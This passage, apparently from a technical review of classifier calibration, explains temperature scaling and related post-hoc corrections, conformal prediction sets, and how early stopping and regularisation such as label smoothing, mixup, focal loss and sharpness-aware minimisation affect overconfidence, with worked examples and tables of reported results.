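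Testing whether reusing training images increases overconfidence would take two sets of runs. The first would make 1, 10 and 100 passes over the same 100,000 images, so training would get longer as reuse increased. The second would show the network a million images once, 100,000 images ten times or 10,000 images 100 times, so the length of training would stay fixed but the amount of data would shrink as reuse increased. If overconfidence increased with reuse in both sets, neither longer training nor less data could explain both increases on its own.

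A test of model size would keep the images and the number of passes fixed and vary the network from too small to memorise its training set to far larger than necessary. If memorisation is the only cause of overconfidence, the networks too small to memorise should not be overconfident. If limited data is enough to cause it, those networks should be somewhat overconfident, and less so with more images per weight. Repeating the test on convolutional networks and transformers would show whether their ECE still differs when their generalisation gaps are equal.

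To test the effect of label noise, one could swap the labels of a random 20% of the cars and trucks. A network that learned the real pattern and ignored the noise would have a training error of about 20% and a confidence of about 80%. It could get well below that error only by memorising swapped labels. If memorisation causes overconfidence, overconfidence should grow sharply once training error falls below 20%, and a network that saw only fresh images should stay near 80% confidence however long it trained.

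## Is it enough to rescale the outputs after training?

If memorisation makes the logits too large but leaves their order reliable, dividing them all by the same number should correct the probabilities. Guo and colleagues proposed this correction in 2017 and named it temperature scaling. It takes seconds and needs no retraining, so engineers usually try it first.

### How temperature scaling works

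Engineers freeze the trained network, run held-out images through it and record the logits $z_i$ and the labels $y_i$. They then search for the temperature $T$ that minimises the average cross-entropy on those images:

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\, \text{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

From then on, they divide the logits of every new image by this $T$ before the softmax.

If the logits are 8, 4 and 2, the confidence at $T = 1$ is 0.98. At $T = 2$ the logits become 4, 2 and 1, and the confidence falls to 0.84. At $T = 4$ it is 0.63. The first class has the highest probability at every temperature, so the predictions and the accuracy don't change.

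The best temperature has a simple property, which follows from setting the slope of $L$ to zero. On average over the held-out images, the logit of the recorded label equals the logit that the rescaled probabilities $p_{i,k}$ would lead one to expect:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k p_{i,k}\, z_{i,k}$$

Suppose a two-class network gives its chosen class a logit of 6 and the other class 0 on every image, and is right 90% of the time. The recorded labels then have an average logit of 5.4. At the best temperature, the expected logit under the rescaled confidence $c$ equals this average, so $6c = 5.4$, which gives a confidence of 0.9 and a temperature of 2.73. Rescaling lowers the held-out loss from 0.602 to 0.325, undoing all the harm from the growing logits in the earlier worked example.

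The images must be held out because, as Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) note in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, a network's outputs on its training data have a different distribution from its outputs on new data. If the network has memorised its training set, every training margin is positive, so lowering $T$, which scales up the logits, always reduces the training loss. A search on the training set therefore pushes $T$ towards 0 and the network's confidence in every prediction towards 1.

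### Older and more flexible corrections

Temperature scaling is a simplified form of Platt scaling, a method from 1999 that turns a two-class score $z$ into the probability $s(az + b)$, where $s$ is the logistic curve. Platt scaling fits both $a$ and $b$ on held-out data. Temperature scaling omits $b$, which can correct a classifier that leans towards one class.

Histogram binning sorts held-out predictions into bins by their probability for a class, then replaces every probability in a bin with the share of the bin's examples that belong to the class. Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it chooses the steps from the data and never lets them go down. If a classifier gives four examples probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the second and fourth belong to the class, isotonic regression assigns them 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. It no longer distinguishes the two middle examples,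 and it gives the outer two extreme values based on one example each.

With more than two classes, both staircase methods correct one class at a time and then rescale the results to sum to 1, which can change the predicted class. Matrix scaling corrects all the logits together, replacing $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix. Vector scaling restricts $W$ to a diagonal matrix, so each class has its own multiplier.

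The table shows the ECE that Guo and colleagues measured before and after these corrections.

| Network and dataset | None | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.211 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
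| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.022 | did not converge | 0.044 | 0.048 |

Vector scaling can give each class a different multiplier, but the multipliers it learned were nearly the same. This supports the idea that the networks' main fault was that their outputs were all off by about the same factor.

Matrix scaling failed because it overfitted the held-out images used to tune it. On CIFAR-10, it fitted 110 parameters to 5,000 images. On CIFAR-100, it fitted 10,100 parameters to the same number of images and left the network more badly calibrated than before. On ImageNet, it fitted about a million parameters to 25,000 images.

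### Networks that memorised small training sets

In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) provide the best evidence that rescaling can be enough. They trained networks on subsets of ImageNet and three smaller datasets, using 90% of the available images for training and 10% to choose the temperature. They updated the temperature throughout training without letting it affect the weights, so they could track the held-out cross-entropy with and without rescaling.

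A ResNet-101 memorised the smaller ImageNet subsets within a few thousand steps. Without rescaling, its cross-entropy then rose steeply while its error rate stayed almost level. With rescaling, the cross-entropy stayed almost level too, and it closely tracked the error rate across architectures and training-set sizes, even for networks far larger than their training sets. With only about 2.3 training images per class, a ResNet with 16 times the usual number of weights did no worse than the standard one.

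Bornschein and colleagues conclude that continued training mostly makes such networks overconfident and hardly damages their decision boundaries. This is what we would expect if memorisation does harm by making the logits too large. However, they regularly saw a small loss of performance around the point where the training error levelled off, which temperature scaling can't repair. A later section covers how the stopping point interacts with rescaling.

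### What one number cannot correct

The average loss can be low even when a network is underconfident on some kinds of image and overconfident on others. Suppose a two-class network gives every image a confidence of 0.982. Half the images show common breeds, on which it is right 98% of the time, and half show rare breeds, on which it is right 70%. The best temperature is 2.41, which lowers every confidence to 0.84, the overall accuracy. The ECE is now zero, but the network is underconfident by 14 points on common breeds and overconfident by 14 points on rare ones.

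Rescaling lowers the cross-entropy in this example from 0.658 to 0.440. No other correction of the probabilities could lower it more, because the network gives images of common and rare breeds the same probabilities. The remaining 0.440 is the network's refinement error. A network that could tell the common breeds from the rare ones could reach 0.354, but it would have to learn the difference during training.

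Sometimes the errors vary with the logits themselves, and then a more flexible correction does help. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, work out the ideal correction for a linear classifier when the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The logits of each class then do too. With means $m_1$ and $m_0$, variances $v_1$ and $v_0$, and equally common classes, the true log-odds at logit $z$ are

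$$-\frac{(z-m_1)^2}{2v_1} + \frac{(z-m_0)^2}{2v_0} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{v_0}{v_1}$$

If the variances are equal, the squares of $z$ cancel and Platt scaling is exactly right. Temperature scaling is exactly right if the two means also lie equally far from zero on opposite sides. If the variances differ, the correct log-odds are a curved function of $z$. Suppose cats have a mean logit of 2 and a variance of 1, while dogs have a mean of −2 and a variance of 4. A logit of 4 then means a 96% chance of a cat, but a logit of 6 means only 67%, because dogs' logits are more spread out. Temperature scaling can't reproduce this drop because it always gives a higher logit a higher probability.

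### Errors that the bins hide

The low calibration errors for temperature scaling in the table above may be underestimates, because of how they were measured. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, sorting predictions into bins can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. They applied Platt scaling to the confidences of an ImageNet network, using 20,000 images to fit it and 25,000 others to measure the result. With 15 bins, the number that Guo and colleagues used, the measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the actual error was at least twice that. These figures use a root-mean-square version of ECE, but they found the same pattern with ordinary ECE.

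Nobody can measure the true error of a correction with a continuous range of outputs without assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. Kumar and colleagues instead fit a smooth function, sort its outputs into bins and replace each output with its bin's average. This leaves only $B$ possible values, each of which can be checked against the labels. Histogram binning also allows this check, but it needs on the order of $B/\epsilon^2$ held-out examples to reach an error of $\epsilon$, while their method needs about $B + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 output values and an error of 0.05, histogram binning needs 40,000 examples and their method needs 500, leaving out constants and logarithms.

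### Classes that overlap

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves that temperature scaling can fail badly for networks that memorise, even when the temperature is chosen using the true probabilities. The theorem concerns classes that share some of their inputs, so the same input can have different labels.

In an example with 100 classes, every image could equally well belong to either of two classes. A network that has memorised its training set treats a new image like the closest training images and gives a large logit to the label they happened to have, which is wrong half the time. Under the theorem's assumption that the remaining logits are all about equal, the network gives the other plausible class about the same probability as each of the 98 impossible ones. The best temperature correctly lowers the confidence to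 0.5, but spreads the other half over 99 classes at about 0.005 each. The average cross-entropy is 2.99, compared with 0.69 for the correct probabilities. The ECE is zero because it measures only the top class.

That assumption about the remaining logits matters a lot. A real network may well give the second-highest logit to the class that looks most similar, and temperature scaling would then shift probability mainly to that class.

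Their experiments are harder to interpret. They trained ResNeXt-50 networks, which are related to ResNets, and flipped some of the training labels between pairs of classes. They compared temperature scaling with mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. These are the test losses on CIFAR-10:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | Mixup, no rescaling |
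|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 3.21 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 5.95 | 1.77 |

At a very high temperature, each of the ten classes gets a probability of almost 10%, so the loss is about 2.30. The best temperature can't give a higher loss than that on the images used to choose it, and it should do about as well on similar test images. Losses of 3.21 and 5.95 therefore suggest that the search stopped far from the best temperature. The same problem appears in a two-class simulation, where Chidambaram and Ge report a loss of 4.30 after temperature scaling, although answering 50% every time would give a loss of 0.69. Mixup may still be better than a well-chosen temperature, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

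### Majority votes and wrong labels

The best temperature also depends on how people labelled the held-out images. Suppose there are a hundred photographs like the earlier blurry one, which seven out of ten people would call a cat. If the dataset records the majority vote, all of them are labelled cat, and the best temperature brings the confidence close to 1. If each label came from one randomly chosen annotator, about thirty would be labelled dog. A single temperature can't fit each photograph's label separately, so the best one would bring the confidence close to the correct value of 0.7. One label per image is therefore enough for temperature scaling, provided nobody has already removed the disagreement between annotators.

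Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared probabilities corrected with ordinary labels with the full spread of human opinion. One test used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human judgements for each CIFAR-10 test image. The other used ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgements for each of a set of ambiguous sentence pairs from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI. Annotators decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

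Dogah chose one temperature using ordinary held-out labels and another using half of the human judgements, then tested both on the other half. The score in the table is the sum of the squared differences between the network's probabilities and the shares of annotators who chose each class, so lower is better.

| Network | Test data | Temperature from ordinary labels | Temperature from human judgements |
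|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H | 0.139 | 0.136 |
| DistilBERT | ChaosNLI (SNLI) | 0.184 | 0.140 |
| BERT-base | ChaosNLI (SNLI) | 0.206 | 0.156 |
| BERT-large | ChaosNLI (SNLI) | 0.318 | 0.265 |
| DistilBERT | ChaosNLI (MNLI) | 0.302 | 0.169 |
| BERT-base | ChaosNLI (MNLI) | 0.284 | 0.165 |
| BERT-large | ChaosNLI (MNLI) | 0.232 | 0.158 |

For photographs, ordinary labels are almost good enough. The average difference across three ResNets was only 0.003, and matching the human judgements required a temperature about 1.3 times as high. For the language networks, the average difference was 0.079, and the temperature had to be roughly 2 to 3.5 times as high.

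Part of the language gap may arise because the ordinary held-out pairs were less ambiguous than those in ChaosNLI. A temperature chosen on such pairs would be too low for ChaosNLI whatever labels they had. Dogah also suggests that the gap grows with the size of the network. But BERT-large was right on only 53% of the SNLI pairs, compared with 75% for the much smaller DistilBERT, so the trend could reflect how well each network had learned the task. Isotonic regression left similar gaps, which suggests that they come from the labels or the choice of examples rather than from the limits of rescaling with a single number.

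Wrong labels have the opposite effect from majority votes, because they make the network look less accurate than it is. If a ten-class network is right 90% of the time and a random 20% of the held-out labels are wrong, its predictions will match only about 72% of the labels. A temperature fitted to those labels leaves the network underconfident by about 18 points.

Penso tested this on chest X-rays by replacing 20% of the held-out labels. The network was well calibrated to start with, at 0.019 on a version of ECE with equally full bins. Temperature scaling with the wrong labels raised that to 0.119. Penso's remedy relies on the fact that random label errors change the accuracy in each bin but not the average confidence. With $k$ classes and an error rate of $\epsilon$, a true accuracy of $A$ appears as

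$$\tilde A = (1-\epsilon)A + \frac{\epsilon}{k-1}(1-A)$$

Solving for $A$ recovers the true accuracy, and one can then choose the temperature that brings the confidence closest to it. This lowered the calibration error to 0.0145, slightly below the 0.0152 that ordinary temperature scaling reached with the original labels. The method requires knowing or estimating the fraction of labels that are wrong, which is easier than working out which ones are wrong.

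### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Matrix scaling failed in 2017 for lack of data, but the extra flexibility is useful if something keeps it in check. The structured matrix scaling of Berta and colleagues starts with ordinary temperature scaling and then replaces the rescaled logits $z$ with

$$(I + \text{diag}(v) + M)\,z + b$$

The vector $v$ adjusts each class's multiplier, $M$ lets the logit of one class affect another, and $b$ shifts each class up or down. When all three are zero, the correction is temperature scaling. Each has a penalty that grows with its number of entries and shrinks as the number of held-out examples increases. The correction therefore stays close to a single temperature when there is little data, and can fix errors specific to a class or a pair of classes when there is more.

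*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments on photographs and tabular data. It ranked them by how much each lowered the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, which avoids the weaknesses of ECE. A correction uses only the network's outputs, so it can't reduce the refinement error, and any fall in the score must come from better calibration. If the correction loses useful distinctions between predictions, the score rises.

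On 20 multiclass image tasks, structured matrix scaling beat the other methods in close to 95% of comparisons, while the uncorrected network won fewer than 20%. Plain matrix scaling was hardly better than a single temperature on average across all the multiclass tasks. Binning methods did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. For two-class problems, the best methods were Platt scaling, a version with an added $z^2$ term like the one in the Gaussian example, and a version that weights $\ln p$ and $\ln(1-p)$ separately.

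These rankings count how often a method wins, not by how much, so a method could rank first with tiny improvements. The benefit of any correction also depends on the classifier. For older two-class models on tabular data, the best correction won only about 60% of comparisons, and leaving the outputs uncorrected won about half.

Other work changes the objective that the correction minimises. According to *h-calibration*, flexible corrections tend to overfit when they minimise cross-entropy or squared error. The paper proposes an objective with a provable limit on the calibration error. Its method keeps the predicted classes unchanged, and the paper reports lower calibration errors than earlier methods. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) moves the correction into training by nesting one optimisation inside another.

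None of these corrections gives the network knowledge it lacks. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that rescaling improves calibration on data from the original source but does not measure epistemic uncertainty. It also notes that rescaled networks can still be confidently wrong under distribution shift, which a later section covers.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

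Conformal prediction uses the network's probabilities, without correcting them, to build a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Adding classes, most probable first, until their probabilities sum to at least 90% can miss that target when the network is overconfident. The first class often reaches 90% by itself, and the set is then wrong whenever the network's top prediction is wrong.

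The standard method, split conformal prediction, sets its threshold on held-out data. For a target of $1-\alpha$, it has three steps:

1. For each of $n$ held-out examples, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the recorded label. A high score means that the label surprised the network.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold $q$.
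3. For a new example, return every class whose probability is at least $1-q$.

With 999 held-out images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.996, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of 0.004 or more.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 positions among them. The chance that it falls within the first 900 is exactly 90%, barring ties, and in that case the right class is in the set. In general, Penso gives the coverage as

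$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(y \in C(x)) \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

where $C(x)$ is the set for input $x$.

This argument holds even if the probabilities are wrong. If the network is overconfident, its errors have scores close to 1, which raises the threshold and adds classes with tiny probabilities to the sets. A network that has learned nothing still gets 90% coverage, but its sets contain most of the classes. Wrong labels in the held-out data also tend to make the sets larger than necessary.

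The guarantee is an average over new cases and over possible held-out sets. With 999 held-out images, the coverage for any particular held-out set typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point. Coverage can vary much more between kinds of cases. If the prediction sets contain the right class for 97% of common breeds and 62% of rare ones, and a fifth of the images show rare breeds, the average is still 90%. Penso cites a proof that no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for each individual input without further assumptions about the data.

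Other scores can make the coverage more even. One adds up all the predicted probabilities that are at least as high as the recorded label's, which tends to give ambiguous images larger sets. But the guarantee still holds only on average, which matters when people treat small sets as safe. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, 600 get a set with a single class and 400 get a larger one. If the right class is in 504 of the single-class sets and 396 of the larger ones, overall coverage is exactly 90%. A hospital that acted on the single-class sets without review would be wrong on 16% of them.

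## Do early stopping and regularisation prevent overconfidence?

An old remedy for overfitting is to stop training before the network memorises its training set. Engineers measure the cross-entropy on held-out images after each pass through the data and keep the weights from the pass where it was lowest. A theorem by Wu and colleagues supports this, because in their model gradient descent reaches well-calibrated weights and later moves away from them. But in experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Soudry and colleagues, the error rate on held-out images kept falling after the cross-entropy had begun to rise. Stopping at the lowest cross-entropy therefore gives up some accuracy, which is unnecessary if temperature scaling can correct the probabilities after training.

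### Two parts of the loss

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues argue for training on in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. They start from a way of splitting any proper loss, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both proper. Write $f(X)$ for the probabilities that the network gives to an input $X$, and $C$ for the actual class frequencies among all inputs that get those same probabilities. For cross-entropy, the expected loss is

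$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k C_k \ln \frac{C_k}{f_k(X)}\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_k C_k \ln C_k\right]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The calibration error is zero only if the network's probabilities match the frequencies. The refinement error is low if the network's outputs separate the classes well, whatever numbers it attaches to them. Berta and colleagues prove that it equals

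$$\min_g\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}\bigl(g(f(X)),\, Y\bigr)\right]$$

where $g$ can be any function that replaces one set of probabilities with another. One can therefore estimate both parts without bins, by fitting a correction and seeing how far the loss falls.

Suppose a two-class network gives all its predictions the same confidence, and training raises both its confidence and its accuracy.

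| Pass | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Refinement error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 88% | 0.000 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.099 | 0.279 | 0.378 |

An engineer who chooses weights by their loss keeps those from pass 20. But after rescaling, the weights from pass 100 would have had a loss of only 0.279.

Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error, the two parts of the loss, while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Calibration error reached its minimum first, and refinement error was still falling when the total loss began to rise. The training pass with the lowest total loss therefore minimised neither error. They left out weight decay in this run to exaggerate the effect, so the two minima would normally be closer together.

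### Stopping on the rescaled loss

Their remedy is to fit a temperature on the held-out images after every pass and record the loss at that temperature. When training ends, the engineer keeps the weights with the lowest recorded loss, together with their temperature. The fitting is quick because the loss is a convex function of $1/T$. Its slope can only rise as $1/T$ grows, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the point where the slope is zero. Cross-validation, which avoids fitting and measuring on the same images, did no better in their tests, perhaps because there is only one number to fit.

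Each network in the table was trained ten times, for 300 passes over the training data each time, with weight decay and data augmentation. 10% of the training images were held out to choose when to stop training and to set the temperature for rescaling. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers. All losses are test losses after temperature scaling.

| Network and dataset | Loss, stopped on ordinary loss | Loss, stopped on rescaled loss | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, rescaled |
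|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The gains are modest, at most about 4%. On CIFAR-100 the loss fell by about 3% while accuracy hardly changed, so the later weights must have separated doubtful predictions from safe ones better. Stopping at the highest held-out accuracy worked almost as well as the new rule on CIFAR-10 but gave a higher loss on the other two datasets.

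Berta and colleagues also tried the rule on 196 tabular datasets, using two kinds of multilayer perceptron and XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees. The rule lowered the test loss on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples. On smaller ones, the results were too noisy to show which rule was better. Berta and colleagues warn that the rescaled loss can overfit a small held-out set.

The rule is still a form of early stopping, and it can avoid harm that rescaling can't fix. Bornschein and colleagues saw performance dip as the training error levelled off. That dip would show up in the rescaled loss, so the rule would select a pass before or after it.

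### Length and direction again

A linear classifier shows why the rule need not conflict with the theorem of Wu and colleagues. In *Rethinking Early Stopping* each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud with covariance $\Sigma$, and the classifier's error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where

$$a = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w^*}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

Multiplying $w$ by a constant leaves $a$ unchanged, so $a$ and the refinement error depend only on the direction of the weights. The calibration error also depends on their length, and it is zero when the logits within each class have a standard deviation of exactly $a$. For example, a classifier with $a = 2.56$ is wrong 10% of the time. If training has raised the standard deviation of its logits within each class to 5.12, dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 reduces it to 2.56 and makes the classifier's probabilities exactly right.

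The damage that Wu and colleagues trace to growing weights comes from the length of the weight vector, so temperature scaling can undo it. But fitting every noisy label can also turn the weight vector in a worse direction, which temperature scaling can't fix. Whether to keep training therefore depends on whether the direction is still improving.

Berta and colleagues worked out which error reaches its minimum first in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, where weakening the penalty acts like training longer. Calibration error does if most features are about equally informative, as it did for photographs. If a few useful features are hidden among many poor ones, as they expect in sparse problems such as genomics, refinement error reaches its minimum first, and further training makes the classifier worse at separating the classes. Choosing the penalty by refinement error instead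 of total loss lowered the predicted loss by 2% in one typical example and by up to 25% in others.

### Wrong labels

Continuing to train does much more harm when many labels are wrong. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a perceptron with two hidden layers on MNIST's handwritten digits after giving some of the training images a random wrong label. The table gives averages over ten runs of 200 passes through the training data, with test accuracy measured against the true labels. The fourth column gives the pass at which the network first reproduced 10% of the wrong labels.

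| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Pass with best accuracy | Memorisation begins | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | – | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 20.0% |

After five passes over training data with 40% of its labels wrong, the network still predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. By the end of training, it reproduced 98% of the wrong labels, and its test accuracy had fallen by 31 points. Temperature scaling could not have recovered any of the lost accuracy, because it doesn't change which digit the network predicts. When the labels were clean, the last 90 passes lowered test accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

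The stopping point can be found using held-out data with noisy labels. If those labels contain the same kind of random errors as the training labels, measured accuracy rises and falls with true accuracy, as long as fewer than 90% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong. Both therefore peak at the same pass, apart from chance variation. Accuracy was between 12 and 66 percentage points lower when training stopped once the training loss levelled off, or ran to the end, than when it stopped at the best pass.

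Stopping before the network memorises wrong labels does not make its probabilities accurate for the true classes either. With 40% wrong labels, the network's average confidence on the training images was about 0.61 around the sixth pass. Around then, it matched 59% of the recorded labels but got about 96% of the true digits right, so its confidence was close to its accuracy on the recorded labels but far too low for the true digits. Anyone who wants probabilities for the true classes would still need to correct them, using clean held-out labels or a known error rate, as in Penso's method.

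When memorisation begins depends on the set-up. When Baygorrea and Gomes mislabelled each digit as the next one up, it began slightly earlier, at passes 7 to 10 (corrected for chance matches). They studied one small architecture, two simple datasets and artificial errors. Real annotators tend to confuse images that look alike, and a network may learn these errors as if they were a genuine pattern.

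### How regularisation limits confidence

Early stopping shortens training without changing the loss. Regularisation changes the training objective so that predicting with full certainty is no longer optimal, even for a network that fits every label.

Weight decay adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. Take a two-class classifier with a single weight $w$, which equals its margin on every training example. Without the penalty, $w$ grows forever. With it, $w$ stops where the slopes of the loss and the penalty balance:

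$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w}} = \lambda w$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ the margin stops growing at 1.63, which gives a confidence of 0.84. For $\lambda = 0.01$ the confidence is 0.97, and for $\lambda = 0.0001$ it is 0.9993. The equation doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy on new examples, so engineers have to choose $\lambda$ using held-out data. The value that gives the best accuracy may be too small to prevent overconfidence, as it was for Guo and colleagues' ResNet. They note that the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones, because batch normalisation seemed to make it less necessary.

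With $K$ classes and strength $\varepsilon$, label smoothing changes the target for the recorded label from 1 to $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$ and the target for every other class from 0 to $\varepsilon/K$. For ten classes and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the new targets are 0.955 and 0.005. The loss on a training image is lowest when the probabilities equal the targets, which happens at a margin of $\ln(0.955/0.005) = 5.25$. A larger margin raises the loss. According to *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024), smoothing also limits the size of the last layer's weights and features, so it acts partly like weight decay.

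Mixup trains the network on blends of two random examples:

$$\tilde x = \mu x_i + (1-\mu)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \mu y_i + (1-\mu)y_j$$

where $\mu$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 and 0.3, so the best margin is only 0.85. The network also rarely sees the same blend twice, which makes memorising harder. *On Mixup Training* (2019) attributes much of the benefit to the mixed labels, because giving probability to more than one class keeps the largest logit from growing far above the rest. The benefit is not guaranteed. Gawlikowski and colleagues cite later work which argues that the ambiguity of the blended images itself affects calibration.

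Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already predicts well:

$$-(1-p_y)^\gamma \ln p_y$$

With $\gamma = 3$, focal loss is a thousandth of cross-entropy for an example whose label is given a probability of 0.9, and an eighth for one given 0.5. Focal loss is not a proper loss. If an image truly has a 90% chance of being a cat, the expected focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest when the network predicts about 65%, so even unlimited data would produce underconfident networks. Focal loss helps because this underconfidence counteracts the overconfidence that memorisation causes, though the two might not cancel.

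That also explains why combining remedies can overcorrect. In *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning* (2022), mixup and focal loss each reduced overconfidence on CIFAR-10, but using both made the network underconfident and its calibration worse. Combining mixup with ensembles can also cause underconfidence, which the next section covers.

### Does the benefit survive temperature scaling?

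All these methods lower confidence during training. Temperature scaling lowers it afterwards, so the training methods are worth using only if they do something that temperature scaling can't. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. Each cell gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling.

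| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

Plain cross-entropy was the worst on every dataset before rescaling and the best or tied for best afterwards. Focal loss also reduced accuracy, from 90.5% to 87.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups.

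Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the logits. Under cross-entropy, the largest logits varied widely between training images, and tended to be higher for images the network had learned early than for those it had learned late. Label smoothing narrowed this range, leaving easy and hard images with similar largest logits. Temperature scaling can widen the range again but can't restore lost differences between images. If this is right, label smoothing lowers calibration error but raises refinement error.

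The comparison is somewhat unfair to the regularised networks, because Wang and colleagues set the strength of each method to minimise ECE on the test data before rescaling. A weaker setting might have done better after rescaling. Still, *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* reports the same reversal on CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy matched or beat label smoothing once both had a fitted temperature. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that most methods meant to improve confidence estimates make misclassified examples harder to detect, as one would expect if they reduce the difference in confidence between easy and hard images.

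*OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) tests an optimiser designed to improve the decision boundary without simply scaling up the outputs. On CIFAR-10, it gave an ECE of 0.161, compared with 0.168 for stochastic gradient descent. After temperature scaling, both had an ECE of 0.015, so preventing a little of the growth in the logits gave no further benefit in ECE once a temperature had removed all of it.

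Wang and colleagues then tested whether an inverse focal loss, $-(1+p_y)^\gamma \ln p_y$, would work even better. It gives more weight to confident examples and usually made the networks more overconfident, but after temperature scaling it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy was already very good on SVHN, and a mild focal loss did best on 20 Newsgroups, so these results don't justify encouraging overconfidence in general.

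### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the clearest exception to the pattern. At each step it moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, measures the slope there, and applies that slope to the original weights:

$$\tilde w = w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each step needs two slopes instead of one, so it takes about twice the computation. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared sharpness-aware minimization with ordinary training and other remedies. The ImageNet networks were not pretrained.

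| Network and dataset | Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.8% | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| | Focal loss | 95.9% | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| | Mixup | 96.3% | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| | SAM | 96.9% | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.0% | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| | SAM | 77.3% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
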